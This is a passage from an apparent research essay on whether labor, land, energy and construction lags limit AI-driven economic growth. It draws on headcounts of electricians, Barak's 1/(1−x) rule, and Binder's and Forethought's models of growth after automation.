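*Past Automation and Future A.I.* is still preliminary, and its numbers have changed between versions. The figures above come from the March 2026 version. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written in July, cites growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, presumably from a later version. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links.

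The automation rate determines the result. In the historical scenario, machines take on 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and in the computer scenario about 4%. Jones and Tonetti calculate the strength of the feedback between output, research and automation. If it exceeds 1, growth explodes. It is 0.95 in the historical scenario and 2.06 in the computer scenario. The historical value is so close to 1 that a small error in measuring past automation would be enough to put it above.

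Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, object that people who expect bottlenecks rarely say how large those bottlenecks are. They define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, and put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. They accept that land, energy and capital could limit growth because their supply is hard to expand quickly.

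In their own model, growth accelerates by itself if inputs that investment can multiply, such as machines and AI workers, account for more than 68% of production. This leaves just under 32% for inputs in fixed supply, far more than the share of site labor, land and approvals in a data center today.

But their model keeps that share constant, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If σ is 0.5 and the supply of slow inputs is fixed, a 5% share rises to just over 32% when the other inputs grow ninefold, and output rises to 6.4 times its starting level.

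## Whether slow inputs can hold back the compute, chip and energy loop

Building 100 gigawatts of data centers a year would take a million site workers, at 10,000 worker-years per gigawatt (the Abilene estimate, rounded down slightly). That is 12% of US construction workers, who now number about 8.4 million. The trade group Associated General Contractors of America (2025) put the number at 8,332,000 in November 2025, and its *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026) reports growth of 1.3% in the year to September 2026.

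The country is a long way from adding 100 gigawatts a year. A facility costs $11.2 billion per gigawatt, excluding land, so the current $85 billion a year of spending on data center buildings pays for about 8 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 38 gigawatts for 2027 is much higher, perhaps because it counts capacity differently or includes other countries. How many more times construction can double before it runs out of workers depends heavily on which figure is more accurate.

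### How many workers are left

Electricians would run short before construction workers as a whole. US electrical contractors have a payroll of $68.4 billion, enough to pay nearly a million people at an assumed average of $70,000 each. If about 70% of that pay goes to people who work on site, as in Hawaii, these firms employ roughly 700,000 electricians and helpers. That estimate excludes the self-employed and electricians who work directly for factories and utilities. Electricians work 30–40% of the hours on a data center, so building 100 gigawatts a year would need 300,000 to 400,000 of them, about half the number these firms employ.

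The table gives the most each group could build in a year and how many doublings would bring construction to that level. The group in the second row, from FRED's *All Employees, Nonresidential Specialty Trade Contractors* (2026), covers firms that do electrical, plumbing, steel and similar work on everything except housing.

| Workers available | Number | Most they could build | Doublings from 8 gigawatts a year | Doublings from 38 gigawatts a year |
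|---|---|---|---|---|
| All construction workers | 8.4 million | 840 gigawatts a year | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Nonresidential specialty contractors | 3.0 million | 300 gigawatts a year | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| All electricians | 0.7 million | 200 gigawatts a year | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| A quarter of electricians | 0.18 million | 50 gigawatts a year | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The last row is the most realistic, since homes, hospitals and power lines need electricians too. Spending on data center buildings rose 73% in a year, a pace that doubles it every 15 months. At that rate, if data centers start from 8 gigawatts, they would need a quarter of the country's electricians in a little over three years and all of them in about six. If they start from 38 gigawatts, they would need a quarter within months, which fits Bontigui and colleagues' forecast of a national shortage in 2027.

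The construction labor market is already tight. Construction unemployment was 3.6% in October, compared with 4.1% across all industries, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). Construction wages rose 4.3% in the year to September, while average private-sector pay rose 3.0% in the year to November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Yet total construction employment hardly changed in October or November.

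Data centers therefore seem to be getting many of their workers from other kinds of building. Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026) credits data centers, power projects and factories with driving demand while other areas lose jobs. In *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*, Obando (2026) quotes the group's chief economist as saying that other projects are "being held back". This can continue for a while, but it can't supply enough workers for several doublings.

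The country has enough people. A million workers is 0.6% of a labor force of 170.5 million, and 6.9 million people are unemployed. The difficulty is training them, because an electrician's apprenticeship takes four to five years, about as long as three or four doublings take at the current pace.

Fab construction also adds to the labor bill per gigawatt, by less than a tenth on most of the earlier estimates, and power plants add more. If labor is the same share of a power plant's cost as of a data center facility's, a plant costing $6 billion to $8 billion takes another 4,000 to 8,000 worker-years per gigawatt, which uses up roughly half a doubling of growth or more.

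Factory-built designs and better chips let the same number of workers support more computing. Bontigui and colleagues' factory-built design cuts licensed electricians' hours by about 85%, so the same electricians could support 2.7 more doublings of construction, although the factories would need more workers. With Rubin racks, the same crews' work supports more than twice as much computing as with the previous generation.

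### How much land is left

An electrician who finishes one data center moves to the next, but the land under the first stays in use. Land therefore limits the total gigawatts in operation rather than the gigawatts built each year.

At the 500 acres per gigawatt assumed earlier, 100 gigawatts of data centers cover 50,000 acres, or 78 square miles. The 48 contiguous states have about 1.9 billion acres, and 1% of that would hold 38,000 gigawatts. Reaching that from 100 gigawatts in operation would take more than eight doublings.

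Solar power changes the result, because the panels for a gigawatt of continuous supply take about 17,000 acres. Data centers with their own solar farms would fill 1% of the contiguous states at around 1,090 gigawatts, after 3.4 doublings, and 10% after 6.8. Even 1,090 gigawatts is more than twice the average output of all US power plants, roughly 500 gigawatts. Gas or nuclear plants would need far less land. So for the next several doublings, the scarce land is mainly land with a power connection and permission to build.

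*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reaches a similar view of natural resources in general. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and that share isn't noticeably rising. Sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use energy.

Their model shows how little a fixed supply of land might slow an automated economy. If land always receives 5% of income and machines can do all the work, the long-run growth rate is

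growth of output = growth of technology ÷ land's share

Technology that improves by 1% a year then supports growth of 20% a year. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. With a lower elasticity, land's share would rise and growth would eventually stop, but land's current share does not suggest that this is close.

### The 1/(1−*x*) rule

Headcounts show when workers run short but not how much faster the loop could run if AI did part of the work. In an essay on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak writes that if AI fully automates an industry that makes up a fraction *x* of the economy, total output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1−*x*). He estimates that office work and other mental labor make up at least 30% of GDP. Automating 30% would raise output by at most 43%, or about 3.5% a year over a decade.

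The rule comes from a model by the economist Benjamin Jones. Suppose that people still have to do a fraction *ρ* of the tasks, and that AI does the others *λ* times as productively as people did. Productivity then rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *λ*)

If people keep 10% of the tasks and AI is 10 times as productive at the rest, overall productivity rises 5.3-fold. If AI is 100 times as productive at them, overall productivity rises 9.2-fold. The gain can never exceed 10-fold, however productive AI becomes.

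This is the previous section's cost limit for fixed proportions, with 1 − *x* as the slow share, so it assumes that people can move from the automated tasks to the rest.

Barak doesn't think the limit is permanent, because the fraction of tasks left to people could keep shrinking. If AI automates a substantial fraction of the remaining tasks each year, such as 9%, he expects growth on the scale of the industrial revolution within one to two decades.

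### Whether the loop can grow without the rest of the economy

Critics of the rule reject its premise that all industries have to grow together. A country that makes ten times as many chips doesn't need ten times as many haircuts. During the industrial revolution, factories competed with farms for workers until machinery reduced the number of workers farms needed, which left enough for both. The critics describe the economy as a network, in which a group of industries can grow on its own if it buys little from the others.

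This objection is right about haircuts, so the rule should use the share of the loop's own costs that goes to slow inputs, not an industry's share of GDP. On-site labor, land and approvals make up about 7% of a data center's capital cost, which gives a limit of 14-fold, compared with the 1.4-fold limit from automating 30% of GDP.

The objection also requires that the growing group buy little from outside. In the critics' main example, automated mines and factories make more mines and factories, and trade for the few things they can't make, such as semiconductors. Chips can't be a minor import for the AI production loop, because IT equipment is 68% of a data center's capital cost. So the loop has to include chip factories, their toolmakers and the toolmakers' suppliers.

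Today's loop is far from self-contained, because those suppliers employ many people. Labor across the supply chain costs $11 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt, or 43–67% of the capital cost excluding Nvidia's and TSMC's profits. At an assumed $100,000 per worker-year, building 100 gigawatts a year would take 11 million to 17 million workers worldwide, equal to 6–10% of the US labor force.

Suppose AI took over all the office work in this supply chain but none of the manual work. If manual work is half of the labor, as assumed earlier, it makes up about 21–34% of the cost excluding the two companies' profits. The rule still applies, but to the loop rather than the whole economy, and it limits the gain to between three and five times.

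Defenders of the rule also argue that industries are too closely linked for any group of them to separate from the rest. Nearly every product depends on steel, concrete or copper wire, directly or through a few suppliers. A group that made all its own inputs would have to include most kinds of industry and might have to be as large as the economy of a big country.

The links are real, but the group doesn't have to be as large as the whole economy, because most factories now make consumer goods. Four industries (construction, machinery, motor vehicles, and professional and technical services) produce nearly two thirds of US investment goods but account for only 10–15% of the value the economy adds. An expanding loop would depend mostly on industries like these, and because they include construction, it would still need slow inputs.

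Labor is these industries' closest tie to the rest of the economy. If machines could do all the work in them, the loop could expand without drawing workers from elsewhere. Restrepo (2025) similarly distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work. In his model, AI can do any valuable work given enough computing. The economy then automates all the bottleneck work and keeps growing with its supply of computing, even if people still do some of the supplementary work.

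Trammell and Korinek show how both sides of the dispute could be partly right. If machines can make more machines without human help, the stock of machines can grow rapidly even while consumer goods still need people. If machines receive a constant third of the income from making consumer goods, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines. If machines and people are harder to substitute for each other, slow improvement in what people can do holds consumption back, however many machines there are. The number of chips and power plants could therefore grow explosively while living standards grow at a fairly ordinary rate.

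### Growth after full automation

Damon Binder assumes in his input-output calculations that robots and computers replace every worker and that production methods otherwise stay as they are today. According to Forethought, he trained as a physicist and works on biosecurity at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

The calculation uses the earlier tables for purchases (*A*), wear (*D*) and the stock of equipment and buildings (*K*) to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest when the economy reinvests everything it produces. Suppose the economy has only one industry, and each dollar of its yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment, and requires $1 of equipment and buildings. The remaining 40 cents can pay for new capacity, so the industry grows at a rate of 0.4 a year and doubles in about 21 months.

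Binder does this for 398 US industries. The table gives his results for plants that produce as much as they could in a national emergency.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing in place of workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also more expensive mining and construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also some output for consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

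The second row doubles the equipment needed for mining, to allow for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. It also assumes that new structures take an average of six months to become useful and new equipment one month. Running every plant continuously would shorten the 14 months to nine.

In this model, with plants used as they are now, growth could reach 0.61 a year if labor were free. Paying for the robots and computing that replace workers lowers that only to 0.56. Once machines can do all the work, growth depends mainly on how much equipment each industry needs and how long that equipment takes to build.

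An economy can't reach this pace at once, because today's factories produce too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Binder therefore also calculates the fastest route from the present US economy that doesn't let consumption fall. Machinery and metal production can double within months. Of the industries that matter most, energy takes the longest to expand, since power plants need a lot of equipment and the energy industry is already large.

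| Assumptions | Energy output doubles after | Quadruples after |
|---|---|---|
| Current plant use, no lags | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Emergency plant use, no lags | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Emergency plant use, half-year lag, half of output saved | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |

Even in the fastest case, energy output can't double within two years of full automation. Demolishing unneeded buildings and reusing their parts would save a few months at most.

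This limit would affect AI directly. Building 100 gigawatts of server power a year would add about 120 gigawatts of electricity demand a year, including cooling and losses. After roughly four years at that rate, data centers would use as much power as the whole country does today. Energy output takes about that long to double in Binder's more realistic case, and the new machinery and metal plants would need part of the increase. So in its first few years, a fully automated economy might not build data centers much faster than half of today's electricians could.

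Lags matter more as growth gets faster. In Binder's simplest version, with one industry and a single lag, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *g*₀ × e^(−*g* × lag)

where *g*₀ is the growth rate without a lag. The effective lag is about half the construction time, because builders spend the money gradually. Taking 0.79 as *g*₀ and applying the time a fab takes in Taiwan or the United States to all investment gives the following results.

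| Pace of construction | Effective lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | none | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Taiwanese fab (19 months) | 0.8 years | 0.52 | 16 months |
| US fab (38 months) | 1.6 years | 0.41 | 20 months |

Moving from Taiwan's pace to the United States' would slow growth by about a fifth. The true effect of permits is smaller, because owners spend little while they wait for approval. But they would have to apply very early. If capacity doubles every year and approvals take two years, owners must apply now for projects four times as large in total as the ones they are starting.

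Binder's figures probably understate how hard it would be to expand chip production. His data on equipment are less detailed than his data on purchases, so his equipment figure for chipmaking is the average for a broader industry. The tables also predate the AI boom. He doubts that chips would hold back the whole economy, because they are a small part of all equipment, but he hasn't studied the question in detail. Limits on chip production matter much more for the AI loop, where chips are the main expense.

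These calculations weaken the argument that growth will be slow because physical production can't expand quickly even without a labor shortage. They don't show when robots will be able to wire a substation or repair a lithography machine. Binder himself says that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

### Growth while people still do the manual work

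Before robots can do all manual work, AI may be able to direct the people who do it. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe this as the first stage of an industrial explosion. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would give them advice as they worked, coordinate crews and change plans when something went wrong. They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold:

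- Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better organisation roughly triples output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- The number of manual workers doubles as office workers change jobs.

The first two gains would multiply a crew's output by six and add 2.6 doublings to every row of the headcount table. Twice as many workers would add one more doubling. Together, these changes could let the loop keep growing at its current pace for several more years without any robots.

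The estimate looks too high for construction. The best workers may be concentrated in the best firms, so multiplying the two gains may count some of the same advantage twice. Top firms also tend to have better equipment, products or locations, which advice through an earpiece can't provide. Binder considers the same kind of improvement and assumes that better management would raise output by only 10% outside manufacturing, which would add 0.1 doublings. His figure measures output per unit of all inputs rather than per worker.

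AI guidance could still help most where electricians are scarce. If less experienced workers could do reliable work under it, builders wouldn't need to wait for them to finish a full apprenticeship. But licensing laws would have to allow this, and an error in high-voltage equipment can kill people.

Davidson and Hadshar expect that after this stage, robots that can build more robots will double in number about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. One of their two methods starts from the value that US factories add each year, which is about half the value of their buildings and equipment. This ratio suggests a doubling time of two years, which they shorten mainly because automated plants could run day and night under better management. The result agrees with Binder's but isn't independent of it, since Binder helped suggest the method.

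The history of construction gives much less reason for hope about the years before robots. Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends*, estimate that productivity in US construction fell by an average of 0.23% a year from 1950 to 2018, so the same labor and equipment produced about 15% less by the end of the period. They attribute roughly one percentage point of the fall in US trend growth between 1950 and 1980 to construction.

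Construction accounted for only about 5% of private output over the full period, so its direct effect should have been small. Investment made the effect larger. When construction becomes less productive, every other industry gets fewer buildings for its money, and so do the industries that make machines for those buildings. A version with only two industries, one making consumer goods and the other making investment goods, gives the total effect on GDP growth of one extra percentage point of growth in the second:

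effect = *s* + *α* ÷ (1 − *α*)

Here *s* is the investment industry's share of GDP and *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of equipment and buildings. With *s* at 20% and *α* at one third, the effect is 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 based on the industry's share alone. In the full model with 16 industries, construction's influence on GDP growth is about three times its share.

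The AI loop is also mostly investment, so a similar multiplier should apply. But buildings matter less to the loop than to the ordinary economy. Structures make up about half of the productive capital in Binder's tables, whereas the building and sitework are 5% of a data center's capital cost and the entire facility is 32%. Past construction spending also included houses, roads and offices, which don't have to grow in proportion to AI chips.

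The measured decline in productivity is uncertain because of the problems with construction price indexes described earlier. On the other hand, Foerster and colleagues assume an elasticity of 1, so their model leaves out any rise in construction's share of spending as chips get cheaper. If that share rose, each year of stagnant construction productivity would slow the loop more than the year before.
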